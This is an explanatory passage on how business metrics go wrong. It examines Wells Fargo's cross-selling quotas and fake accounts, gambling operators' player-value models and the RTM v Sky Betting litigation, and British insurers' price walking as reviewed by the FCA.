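Cross-selling means selling another product to an existing customer. Richard Kovacevich, later chief executive of Wells Fargo, had started a cross-selling programme called "GR-8" at another bank, Norwest. The two banks merged in 1998, and Wells Fargo, which had not measured cross-selling systematically before, adopted Norwest's approach. The aim was eight products per household, and the slogan was "eight is great". This history comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors based on 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents.

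Counting products per customer was a plausible way to measure customer value, because a household that keeps its wages, savings and mortgage at one bank brings in more money than one with a single account, and would find it harder to leave. Wells Fargo told investors that cross-selling raised its revenue and helped it serve customers better, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it settled with prosecutors in 2020. From at least 2000 until 2016, the bank reported the number of products per household to investors. The figure was about six by the end of 2013. Some executives' pay depended on its growth.

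The published figure then began to drive the sales plans. In October 2012 the retail division's risk officer asked why the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, was making a plan that they knew staff could not achieve. The head of deposit products replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

### From a ratio to a daily quota

A branch employee has little influence over a national average, so the bank turned the average into sales goals. Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set yearly goals, which managers divided among regions, branches and individual bankers. People at the bank called the yearly goals "50/50 plans" because the leadership expected only half of the regions to meet them.

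Daily reports ranked managers by sales. Every January the bank raised the daily targets in a campaign called "Jump into January". In Los Angeles, district managers wore themed costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager ran between the lines to a whiteboard to report the branch's sales. In Arizona, the campaign continued through the year with "Fly into February" and "March into March".

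In early 2012, bankers could also earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, or $500 for averaging eleven. With roughly 63 working days in a quarter, the difference comes to about $2 for each additional sale.

Each year's plan also called for growth over the previous year's sales. Those sales included accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open even more useless accounts to reach the new target.

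### The cheapest ways to raise the count

An honest sale requires a customer who needs the product and does not already have it. By about 2010, there were too few such customers to meet the sales plans, and it was quicker to open an account without asking the customer. The bank knew that an empty account was worth little, so it attached conditions to some kinds of sales credit, and staff then faked whatever the conditions required. The examples below come from facts Wells Fargo admitted to the Department of Justice and from the report by its independent directors.

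| What the bank rewarded | What some staff did |
|---|---|
| A new account | Forged the customer's signature |
| A new account with money in it, at one time $100 | Moved the customer's own money in from another account |
| An online banking profile, which required an active debit card | Ordered a card without consent and made up a PIN |
| A bill-payment service that had made a payment | Persuaded the customer to make a token payment |
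| A high score in the customer survey | Replaced the customer's phone number so that nobody could call |

The second practice was known as "simulated funding". The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer finance, gives the bank's own count for May 2011 to July 2015. Staff opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised and that staff may have funded in this way. They also submitted 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised.

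Consultants identified suspicious accounts from the bank's data, and some of these may have been genuine accounts that customers opened, moved the minimum into and then forgot about. But the analysis covers only four years of a practice that went back to at least 2002. Investigators later raised the number of unauthorised accounts to more than 3 million, according to the trade publication Dodd Frank Update.

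Staff opened many other accounts without forgery, by talking customers into second and third accounts that served no purpose or by opening accounts for their own relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18 and a husband with 21. A manager in Arizona complained that district managers there taught branches to invent needs so they could open several accounts for a customer on the same day.

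### Why more products did not make better customers

Suppose satisfied customers do bring a bank more of their business. A household might open a savings account and later take out a credit card because it already trusts the bank. Households with more products would then tend to be more loyal and more profitable. An analyst who sees only the bank's records could easily conclude that each additional product creates some of that loyalty.

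Suppose a banker with a quota opens a second current account for a household that has three products. The household now has four, but it trusts the bank no more than before and has no more money to deposit. In other households, a fourth product was a sign of a good relationship because they had chosen it. Raising the count without improving the relationship is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The adversarial variant also applies once staff falsify records to get credit toward their quotas.

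The bank's belief may have been partly right. A household that pays its bills from an account has to move those payments before leaving, so regular use of a product could itself raise retention. But the published count gave equal weight to unused products, which could not have this effect. Debit cards were the largest category, and an unused card could be counted for up to four years.

To find out whether selling more products made customers more loyal, the bank would have had to measure uplift, for example by offering another product to customers chosen at random. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, raised a related question in September 2012 when he asked how managers could tell that the products they sold were of high quality and benefited the customer. Raphaelson replied with a presentation that used a lot of jargon, gave few figures, and dismissed some of the questions.

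By 2013, growth in the number of products per household did not reflect better customer relationships. The figure rose by 0.11, and Wells Fargo told investors it had achieved a record. But the bank had added international money transfers to the calculation without telling investors, which accounted for 0.04 of the rise. The rest came from an increase in products that customers had not used for at least a year.

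The accounts that drew the most public attention added little to the published figure. When the directors' consultants removed all the unfunded accounts, the suspected cases of simulated funding and the suspect credit cards, the count never fell by more than 0.04. Unused products added far more. In 2015 executives developed an alternative count of products in active use and found that up to 10% of the counted products had gone unused in the past twelve months, or roughly 0.6 products per household on a count of about six. Some of these were probably unrequested debit cards, which the consultants' calculation left out, but customers had agreed to many others. The bank considered publishing the alternative count but never did, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

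### What managers knew

Tolstedt herself had warned in a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, that a bank that rewards sales per day alone is "asking for trouble". She wrote that a bank that looked at one metric would get empty accounts that did not increase revenue or retention.

In the same year, an internal investigator reported that cases of "gaming", the bank's word for faking or manipulating sales, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator concluded that staff cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. Two other banks had revised their incentives and significantly reduced such dismissals. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received the report, but a later memorandum to Tolstedt left out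 its contents.

Eight years later, regional managers were telling her much the same thing. They asked the bank to stop rewarding second current accounts and to stop basing its goals on the previous year's inflated sales. Tolstedt's team thought the managers were asking for easier targets or covering up poor management. Raphaelson told managers it was acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The bank's leaders called the poor accounts "slippage" and compared them to a bread maker that a shopper buys and never uses. The comparison fails for accounts that customers never agreed to open.

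Raphaelson's argument would make some sense if one good account earned the bank more than ten bad ones cost it. A bank might then accept the waste, just as a shop accepts some returns. But testing the argument requires figures for both, and it includes only the bank's costs.

Executives also liked to cite the fact that about 1% of the retail division's staff, roughly 1,000 people, lost their jobs each year for breaking the sales rules. Stumpf took this as proof that the other 99% behaved properly. Wells Fargo's directors point out that the 1% included only people the bank had caught. It was also a yearly figure, so the share who had cheated at some point was higher. In a 2015 email, Stumpf added as reassurance that about two thirds of the dismissals were for interfering with monitoring, for example by changing customers' phone numbers. But some staff changed those numbers so that customers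 would not find out about accounts opened in their names.

Other warning systems failed for similar reasons. The internal auditors rated the controls effective because the bank was detecting and firing offenders, but they did not ask why there were so many. Investigators looked at cases one at a time. Managers counted only fees as harm to customers, and until 2015 they believed that the accounts caused none.

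The decline did show in one measure, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. But even this measure became a quota, and the head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above the required 87.5% and warned of the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100%.

### Who lost, and how little the bank gained

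The direct charges were small, averaging a little over $1 for each of the 2.1 million suspect accounts and applications. According to the CFPB, about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts incurred some $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the credit cards incurred $403,145. The bank was already refunding these fees in 2016, and the CFPB required it to set aside at least $5 million for redress. The bank also misused customers' personal information and damaged some customers' credit ratings.

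Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. Nearly all who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches. Staff turnover reached 41% in one twelve-month period. Senior managers lost their jobs later, and the board took back or withheld more than $180 million of their pay.

The penalties were far larger than the fees. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million: $100 million to the CFPB (*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*), $35 million to the federal banking regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. After those settlements, three sharp drops in the share price reduced the bank's market value by about $7.8 billion. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion, including $500 million for investors, according to the FDIC OIG, the federal deposit insurer's watchdog. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports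 that the bank admitted to creating false records and to identity theft as part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a criminal case as long as the company meets their conditions.

Even without the penalties, this was mostly a proxy failure. Wells Fargo's directors found that low-quality accounts cost the bank money. The bank paid bonuses for some of them and kept having to replace the staff who opened them.

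The measure worked well for years, however, for the executives whose pay depended on the count. Their interests conflicted with those of the shareholders. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that the bank misled shareholders from 2012 to 2016. A measure can therefore fail a company's owners while serving the managers who chose it.

### Did staff confuse the measure with the goal?

Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for when people come to treat a measure as the goal. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler studied it in *Lost in Translation* (2012), an experiment in which participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Participants paid on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to treat the measure as the strategy itself than participants paid on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*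 (2013), they found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to do this.

This explanation may fit some ordinary selling at Wells Fargo, where a banker could sincerely believe that a good customer relationship meant having eight products. It is hard to believe of the fraud, because an employee who moves $100 of a customer's money into a new account, or changes the phone number so that the customer won't hear about it, knows that the customer hasn't asked for the account.

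Fear explains their behaviour better than bonuses do. Lawyers for the directors reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or had resigned after investigations. Most of the dismissed employees admitted misconduct, and they frequently blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. Although fear is a more flattering motive than greed, the bonus of about $2 per additional sale supports their account, as does the investigator's 2004 report, written long before the scandal. The bank had to dismiss staff who were caught, because its insurance did not cover employees known to have acted dishonestly, but many evidently thought it more dangerous to miss the target.

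The remedy suggested by the first experiment, using several measures, was also partly in place. Bankers' bonuses depended on profit and a customer-experience score as well as on sales, though sales carried the most weight. Using several measures may help a manager remember that none of them is the goal, but it gives less protection against a frightened employee, who can falsify survey responses as well as sales.

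Surrogation is more plausible among senior executives. Stumpf praised Tolstedt in 2013 for "record cross-sell" and wrote that the bank fought "like cats and dogs for those numbers". He also saw good results from customer surveys, so he had some independent reason to think customers were happy. Surrogation is harder to attribute to Tolstedt, because her 2004 email shows that she understood the difference between the product count and the customer relationship. She may have lost sight of it later, but the decision to withhold the count of active products from investors suggests that at least some leaders had not.

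Allegations of misconduct peaked at 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 and then fell as the bank eased its sales goals, which fits the fear explanation. But the *Los Angeles Times* had exposed the practices that autumn and the bank had tightened its monitoring, so staff had other reasons to stop.

### What replaced the targets

Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. Its new pay plan made fixed salary a larger share of branch employees' income and tied bonuses to customer service, retention and long-term relationships. In 2012, Loughlin had suggested instead giving each branch a revenue target and letting it decide how to reach it. A revenue target would have removed the reward for empty accounts, but fees on unwanted accounts would still have counted toward it.

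In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, added a penalty that was harder to treat as a cost of doing business. It barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the assets it held at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after the bank had met the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), which left the bank without any public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

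The new bonuses still depend on proxies. Branch staff had already learned to interfere with customer surveys, and a bank can raise retention by making it harder for customers to leave. But branch staff no longer have to meet daily sales quotas to keep their jobs, which removes the main pressure to cheat.

The bank also added checks that do not depend on the seller's word. It sends mystery shoppers to branches and planned 15,000 to 20,000 inspection visits a year. Customers who open an account or credit card get an automatic email asking them to confirm that they authorised it. The email reaches the customer only if the address on file is correct, and the bank's records had contained millions of customer accounts with a Wells Fargo email address, a false phone number or the postal address of a branch or an employee.

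## Lifetime revenue: online gambling

In online gambling, the lifetime revenue from a customer is the money that customer loses to the company. If someone stakes £1,000 in a year and wins back £900, they lose £100 and the company receives £100 in revenue, before tax and the cost of free bets. Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts, by contrast, increased its number of accounts but earned the bank very little.

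Losing money isn't always harmful. A football fan who loses £100 a year may enjoy the matches more for having bet on them, and consider that a fair price. Someone who cannot stop may lose next month's rent. Lifetime revenue counts both people's expected losses the same way, and the person who cannot stop is likely to lose more.

### What operators predict

To build a player-value model, an analyst searches earlier customers' first few weeks of records (how often they deposited, how much they staked, what they played and when) for patterns that came before large losses. The company can then score a new customer long before most of the losses have happened. It may invite high scorers to a VIP scheme with a personal account manager and better bonuses. If a high scorer stops betting, the company may send a free bet to bring them back.

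An English lawsuit revealed many details of one company's system. A recovering gambling addict, whom the courts call RTM, sued the two firms behind Sky Betting and Gaming (Sky) over how it used his data and marketed to him, mainly in 2017 and 2018. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, Sky kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. It also received data from other companies.

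Sky inferred some of these data points itself, such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling or whether the customer was "high value". Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes several models that Sky built from them. One predicted which people who bet before a match would also bet during it, and another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" on a particular product so that Sky could improve its offers to them, though the same flag could have prompted someone to check whether they were all right.

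### Selecting for harm without a diagnosis

Frequent deposits predict future revenue, and so does chasing losses, which means betting more to win back what one has just lost. Both are also common signs of gambling disorder. A model that scores customers higher for these behaviors will pick out a disproportionate number of people with gambling problems, even if it has no data on who has the disorder and nobody at the company intends it.

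Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, of whom 40 have a gambling disorder. Half of those 40 deposit heavily enough to count as high value, compared with 5% of the other 960. The high-value list then contains 20 people with a disorder and 48 without. People with a disorder make up 4% of all customers but 29% of the list.

If everyone on the list loses £3,000 a year and everyone else loses £100, the 68 people on the list provide 69% of the revenue. The 40 people with a disorder provide 21%, about five times their share of customers. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people with a disorder are more likely than others to lose a lot.

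The share of online gambling revenue that comes from people with gambling problems is hard to measure. Operators' records show losses but not diagnoses, while health surveys can screen for gambling problems but rely on people's memory of what they lost. Someone who loses £1,000 at each of three operators looks like three moderate customers unless somebody links the accounts.

Sky's witnesses accepted in court that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be among those most at risk of harm. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded Sky over advertising cookies, which are small files that track people's browsing, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. That finding covered a few weeks in 2023, well after RTM's time as a customer. A value model can direct marketing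 towards vulnerable people even if nobody intends it to.

The marketing can also strengthen the pattern the model has found. Sky used customers' responses to its campaigns in later ones, which the High Court called "something of a continuous feedback loop". Someone with a gambling compulsion may respond to a free bet more readily than other customers. Each response leads to more marketing, and the extra deposits make the customer look more valuable.

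Targeting by uplift would not solve this, because the people whose betting changes most after a free bet may be those who find it hardest to resist.

### A high-value customer of modest means

RTM activated his Sky account in April 2017 and at first received no direct marketing. Sky's records show that he changed his marketing preferences on 26 July, which he did not remember doing, and the marketing began two days later. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that Sky sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018. The emails offered him free bets and special prizes, and he often deposited money as a direct result. When he stopped using the site, Sky was keen to "win back" his custom.

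The Guardian reports that RTM lost £46,000. Decision Marketing gives a similar figure but over ten years, so some of the losses probably fall outside the period in dispute. The marketing cost RTM only the amount it added to his losses. He claimed that the emails made him gamble and lose more. The courts have not determined that amount, because the judge decided to deal with liability before compensation.

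Sky had a constraint that was supposed to protect people like RTM. Sky stopped sending marketing to customers who looked risky enough. RTM never met the conditions, although he was spending all his wages. The High Court found that the financial triggers were "beyond the realistically possible reach of a man of the claimant's modest means".

A trigger that stops marketing to customers once their losses reach a set amount uses the size of a loss as a proxy for harm. If the trigger is £2,000 a month, it catches a surgeon who loses £2,500 of a £12,000 monthly income but misses a warehouse worker who loses all of his £1,800. An operator that knows what customers lose but not what they earn will often make this mistake, and poorer customers will bear most of the harm. Lowering the trigger would catch more of them, but it would also stop marketing to wealthier customers who can easily afford their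 bets, so the operator has a financial reason to keep it high.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026), Sky eventually suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019. By early 2019 he had overcome his gambling problem.

### What the High Court decided

Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in January 2025. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) explains that the issue at trial was what, if anything, RTM had consented to in Sky's marketing. The ruling did not depend on whether a company may profit from an addict or whether Sky had been careless. British law requires consent for cookies and marketing emails, and the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

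RTM had clicked "accept and close" on the cookie notice. In April 2018, Sky renewed its customers' consents ahead of a new data protection law. Its records showed that he scrolled through the terms and the privacy notice, ticked every box and left his marketing preferences unchanged. He said he had not read the notices and would have ticked the boxes to make them go away.

The judge thought the 2018 process was a reasonably robust way of getting consent from customers in general. But she held that a company must be able to show consent in the individual case if a customer challenges it. She asked first whether RTM had understood and wanted what he agreed to and, if not, whether he had freely chosen to agree without informing himself, as most people do when they skip the small print. She also considered whether the evidence was good enough to prove either.

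She found that he had not considered the matter and that his gambling problem had impaired his freedom to choose, so the use of cookies for direct marketing and the marketing itself were unlawful. She said it was possibly "a fine balance" and limited her decision to his circumstances and that period.

The judge accepted that RTM had wanted Sky's marketing, and perhaps even craved it. RTM took up Sky's offers, but on the judge's findings, his responses to them were part of his gambling problem. A high response rate is therefore poor evidence that the offers were good for him, although a company can usually defend an offer by pointing out that customers take it up.

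### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

Sky appealed and won on all five grounds in April 2026. The Court of Appeal held in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) that consent is objective. A company has to prove that the customer did something to signify agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the request met the legal standards, but it doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking.

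The High Court treated a ticked box as evidence of consent that could be misleading, whereas the Court of Appeal treated a tick given in the right conditions as consent itself. Those conditions depend on what the company told its customers, whether it offered them a real choice, and its general relationship with them, and they do not change because one customer is addicted.

Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, gave the practical reason that, under the High Court's test, even a company with the best consent process would break the law whenever a customer had an impairment it could not have known about. The same problem would arise in other trades, such as alcohol sales, and with people whose consent was not free for other reasons, such as blackmail. He accepted that regulation might not protect every problem gambler, but thought that filling the gap was a job for the legislature.

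The argument is strong as an account of consent, which has to mean the same thing for a newsletter as for a casino. It is less reassuring about gambling, because a company can now satisfy the consent rules with a well-designed form, no matter how badly the marketing affects a particular person.

Two of the other grounds concerned how Sky built its profiles. The evidence did not show that it used cookies for the disputed emails and offers, and it built the profiles mainly from customers' transactions. A gambler who refused every cookie would therefore still have given Sky most of the data it needed by betting. The Court of Appeal also found the trial unfair to Sky, because the judge had devised her three-part test herself and had not given the company a proper chance to answer it.

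The appeal judges sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that Sky used his data unfairly and broke other data protection rules. He has also asked for permission to appeal further on the question of consent. The first of three issues listed in the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) is whether consent is purely objective or has subjective elements. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*, he applied on 15 July 2026 and the decision on permission is pending.

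### What a company should have known

The remaining unfairness claim may matter more for player-value models than the consent argument. Warby suggested that marketing might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose. In guidance it updated in August 2026, the ICO similarly said that even valid consent may not be enough if the company knows, or reasonably ought to know, that the person is vulnerable.

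Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Sky's own lawyer had similarly conceded at the trial that a gambling company could not rely on this to market to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know about the problem. The judge never found that Sky had such grounds in RTM's case.

A rule that depends only on what a company knows would give it an incentive not to find out. An "ought to know" standard reduces that incentive, and it should be stricter for a company that updates 500 data points per customer in real time than for a betting shop that takes cash from strangers. But courts still have to decide how much the company should have learned from its data. In negligence law, at least, the standard seems to be moving in the operators' favour. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against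 gambling operators*, reports that the ruling on Luke Ashton's suicide has narrowed the circumstances in which the law treats an operator as knowing about a customer's disorder.

### The operators' case

Operators can fairly say that most of their customers bet without serious harm. Even on the invented high-value list, 48 of the 68 people have no disorder, and treating everyone on it as a patient would be wrong and insulting. But the absolute numbers are large. The Guardian cites official estimates that almost 1.6 million adults in England who gamble may benefit from treatment or support. Officials also estimate that between 117 and 496 excess suicides a year in England are associated with problem gambling. That wide range shows how uncertain the link is, and the estimate does not measure how many of the deaths gambling caused.

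The same data can also reveal who needs help. Sky's suspension of RTM's account suggests that this can work, though it came after more than a year of marketing. A company can use a model that detects unusual activity for marketing or for customer protection. It chooses which team gets the result first and which prevails when they disagree.

Flutter, the gambling group that bought Sky in 2020, says the company has made significant changes since RTM's experience. The High Court also recognised that the industry had developed its practices since then. So the case is good evidence of how one operator worked in 2017 and 2018, but weaker evidence of how it works now. RTM's lawyers say gambling companies may have illegally profiled thousands or even tens of thousands of vulnerable customers. No court has found this, and the appeal removed the ruling they based the claim on.

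More recent failures show that operators do not always apply the safeguards they have. In 2023 the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, fined Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to customers who had signed up to exclude themselves from gambling. Identifying these customers required no subtle prediction, since they had already said that they wanted to stop.

### Would a longer horizon be enough?

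Operators sometimes argue that harming customers is bad business, because people who lose too much soon run out of money, close their accounts or sue. If so, a company trying to maximize lifetime revenue should protect its customers without outside pressure. We can test this on invented customers, using the lifetime-value formula and the coffee shop's discount rate of 10%.

Suppose a casual customer loses £100 a year and has a 0.9 chance of staying each year, while a customer with gambling disorder loses £3,000 a year and has a 0.5 chance of staying. With future revenue discounted at 10% a year, their lifetime revenues are £550 and £5,500. The customer with the disorder is worth thirty times as much in the first year and ten times as much over a lifetime. Even if that customer were certain to leave after one year, the company would earn £3,000, which is still more than the casual customer's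 lifetime revenue.

A company with a longer horizon could still prefer a gentler policy towards the same person. If a spending limit reduces this customer's losses to £1,000 a year but raises the retention rate from 0.5 to 0.9, lifetime revenue at a discount rate of 10% is again £5,500. The company is therefore indifferent to the limit at that rate and prefers it at any lower rate. If retention rises only to 0.8, the limit reduces lifetime revenue at every discount rate, including zero.

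| Policy | Loss a year | Retention rate | Lifetime revenue at 10% | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | £3,000 | 0.5 | £5,500 | £6,000 |
| Limit, large effect on retention | £1,000 | 0.9 | £5,500 | £10,000 |
| Limit, smaller effect on retention | £1,000 | 0.8 | £3,667 | £5,000 |

When the limit greatly increases retention, the customer loses less each year but more in total. This may be an improvement for someone who can afford to lose £1,000 a year, but it lets the company take money for longer from someone who can't. A company that values long-term revenue also has more reason to win back customers who have stopped gambling, some of whom stopped because they were trying to recover from a gambling problem.

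A company that closes this customer's account gives up £5,500 in revenue. Ignoring the costs of serving the customer, closing the account is more profitable only if the expected legal cost of keeping it open is higher than that. A fine the size of Paddy Power's equals the lifetime revenue from 89 such customers. But many harmed customers never sue, and those who do have to prove their case, so the expected legal cost per harmed customer may be far below £5,500.

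So a longer horizon alone does not remove the incentive. It helps when customers who gamble moderately stay much longer, but the company still gains from their losses, so the problem is a conflict of interest rather than a forecasting error. British rules therefore constrain VIP schemes. Since October 2020, the Gambling Commission has required operators to check that customers can afford the spending before making them VIPs, and to look for signs of harm. An affordability check compares losses with the customer's means, which Sky's triggers did not do for RTM.

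## Lifetime margin: home and motor insurance in Britain

Gambling operators predict what a customer will lose, whereas British home and motor insurers predicted what a customer would pay and subtracted what that customer would cost them. This brought the insurers' measure close to what their owners wanted. In a practice the industry calls price walking, many insurers sold the first year of cover below cost and then raised the price at each renewal, most of all for the customers they expected to stay.

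The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, began studying the practice in 2018. Its interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), draws on five years of records from 24 insurers and intermediaries (firms such as brokers that sell insurers' policies). The records cover more than 2 million home policies and nearly 4 million motor policies.

### How insurers built the price

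To set a price, insurers started with the cost of the claims they expected from a customer. For instance, a driver with a one in ten chance each year of a £2,000 accident has expected claims of £200 a year. They then added the costs of running the business, selling the policy and attracting the customer. Finally, they added a margin. Most firms varied it from customer to customer, and only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business.

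Firms chose the margin by predicting how customers would respond to different prices. One kind of model estimated how likely a new customer was to accept a quote, and another how likely an existing customer was to renew. A third predicted who would buy extras such as legal cover or pay in instalments. Firms updated the predictions by testing small price changes.

The models used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of information. Some clearly affected the risk, such as whether a house had a smoke detector. Others, such as the customer's web browser or the time of day, probably indicated more about how closely the customer watched prices than about the risk.

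Suppose two customers each cost £250 a year to insure, and their insurer is choosing between renewal prices of £280 and £310. The first barely reads the renewal letter. Raising her price from £280 to £310 lowers her chance of renewing only from 92% to 90%, so her expected margin rises from £27.60 to £54. The second compares prices online. The same increase lowers his chance of renewing from 80% to 35%, and his expected margin falls from £24 to £21. The insurer therefore charges her £310 and him £280, although they cost the same to insure.

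That calculation covers one year. A lifetime-value model also counts later renewals and any extras the customer may buy. According to the FCA, most firms in the sample used such models, along with the predictions of customer behaviour, to help set prices. Firms also used them to decide how much to spend on marketing and how large a loss to accept on new customers.

Some firms had targets other than lifetime margin. Depending on its strategy at the time, a firm might adjust its margins to maximise profit, retention, sales per quote or the number of customers. The FCA's final report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), says that many firms practised "lifetime value pricing", which it describes as winning customers with introductory discounts and recovering the losses later.

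### What a loyal customer is worth

Suppose a policy costs the insurer £250 a year. The insurer charges £220 in the first year and raises the price by £30 at each renewal. The table shows the expected five-year margin, without discounting, from a customer with a 90% chance of renewing each year and from one with a 50% chance.

| Year | Price | Margin if still a customer | Expected margin, 90% renewal | Expected margin, 50% renewal |
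|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £220 | −£30 | −£30.00 | −£30.00 |
| 2 | £250 | £0 | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| 3 | £280 | £30 | £24.30 | £7.50 |
| 4 | £310 | £60 | £43.74 | £7.50 |
| 5 | £340 | £90 | £59.05 | £5.63 |
| Total | | | about £97 | about −£9 |

The insurer loses money on anyone whose chance of renewing is below about 57%. A customer who stays for all five years pays £150 more than the cover costs. That overpayment funds the discount for someone who finds a new £220 policy every year and pays £150 less than the cover costs over the same period.

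Companies often use lifetime value to decide which customers to look after. In the coffee shop, it favoured the bulk pack over doing nothing because a better deal made Ana more likely to stay. Ana notices what she is getting, but the insurer's most valuable customers renew without comparing prices, so their high retention rate is a reason to charge them more.

Insurers seem to have been good at finding such people. High-margin customers were slightly more likely to renew than others, even though high prices normally drive people away. More than 90% of customers who had been with their insurer for ten years renewed.

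### Six million people and £1.2 billion

The final report compares what new and long-standing customers paid for a typical risk.

| Policy | New customer | Customer for more than five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | 146% |

People who had been with their insurer for five years or more held 10 million policies. Other characteristics of these customers, such as their age, could explain some of the difference. But after the FCA controlled for the characteristics it could observe, customers of more than ten years still paid margins about 25 percentage points higher than new customers in motor insurance and 32 points higher in home insurance. It measured the margin as the share of the price left after expected claims.

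The FCA found that 6 million policyholders paid at least 50% more in 2018 than the average for their risk. They would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average. About 4 million of them had home insurance and accounted for £750 million of the saving, and about 2 million had motor insurance and accounted for £500 million.

Customers as a whole would save less than £1.2 billion under uniform pricing, because other customers were paying less than the average. The figure also covers only one year, and some of those 6 million had received a discount earlier. The FCA acknowledges this, but says the discount and the later overpayment do not balance out for everyone. Frequent switchers get one discount after another, while someone who has stayed for fifteen years paid back their discount long ago.

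Not all of the 6 million customers had been loyal for long. Among those paying high prices, about a quarter of home customers and nearly half of motor customers had been with their provider for less than four years. Insurers could use other information to predict which customers were unlikely to switch, so they did not have to wait to see who stayed.

The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits. Home insurers earned about £25 per policy, including income from extras and investments, on an average premium of £231. Much of the money from loyal customers went on winning new ones. The final report estimates that, besides discounts for new customers, insurers spent £2 billion a year on attracting business, intermediaries £0.3 billion and comparison websites £0.1 billion.

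For each firm, this was a conflict of interest and not a proxy failure. The measure worked, since firms with more renewal business had higher operating profit margins. But the industry spent much of the gain competing for the same customers. An insurer that was alone in giving up first-year discounts would have ranked lower on comparison websites, which list the cheapest quotes first. This may be why many respondents to the FCA, including some in the industry, supported some form of pricing rule that would apply to all firms.

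### How vulnerability entered the price

An insurer's model could pick out vulnerable people without being designed to, just by predicting who would renew at a higher price. Some of the reasons people renew are also reasons they need protection. They may lack confidence with money, find it hard to buy things online, or trust a familiar company to treat them fairly.

Customers who knew little about how insurers set prices paid more. The FCA matched survey answers to policy records and classed about 55% of home customers and 57% of motor customers as possibly unaware of how competitive their price was. Among customers paying high margins, the shares were 69% for home insurance and 65% for motor. People with two or more characteristics of vulnerability were more likely than average to be unaware.

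The direct evidence on vulnerability is mixed. The interim report's summary says that one in three of the surveyed customers who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as little ability to withstand a financial shock. That figure means little without the corresponding one for other customers. Later in the report, the FCA says that none of the four characteristics it asked about was consistently more common among customers on high margins.

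Other findings point to harm in home insurance but not in motor. Customers with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than richer ones for combined buildings and contents cover. People in areas officially classed as "hard-pressed communities" held 14% of the contents-only policies without high margins but 20% of those with very high margins. In motor insurance, the corresponding shares were 11% and 9%.

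Older people also paid more, mainly because they had stayed longer with their insurer. After accounting for this, the FCA found no consistent evidence that insurers charged them more because of their age.

The same information could serve opposite purposes, as with Sky's flag for unusual gambling activity. Some insurers treated a failure to switch or negotiate for several years as a sign that a customer might be vulnerable, but it is also a sign that the customer will accept a higher price. By 2019 most firms had added constraints of their own, such as a cap on the margin from any one customer or an age above which the model could no longer adjust the price. But firms with many long-standing customers usually lowered high margins over several renewals, and those customers kept overpaying while they did so.

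### Making it harder to leave

Insurers could raise retention by making it inconvenient to leave, like the coffee shop with its phone-only subscription. Every firm in the sample offered automatic renewal, usually as the default. Customers generally had to phone to cancel automatic renewal, even if they had bought the policy online. Some insurers stated prominently in renewal notices that customers didn't need to do anything if their details had not changed.

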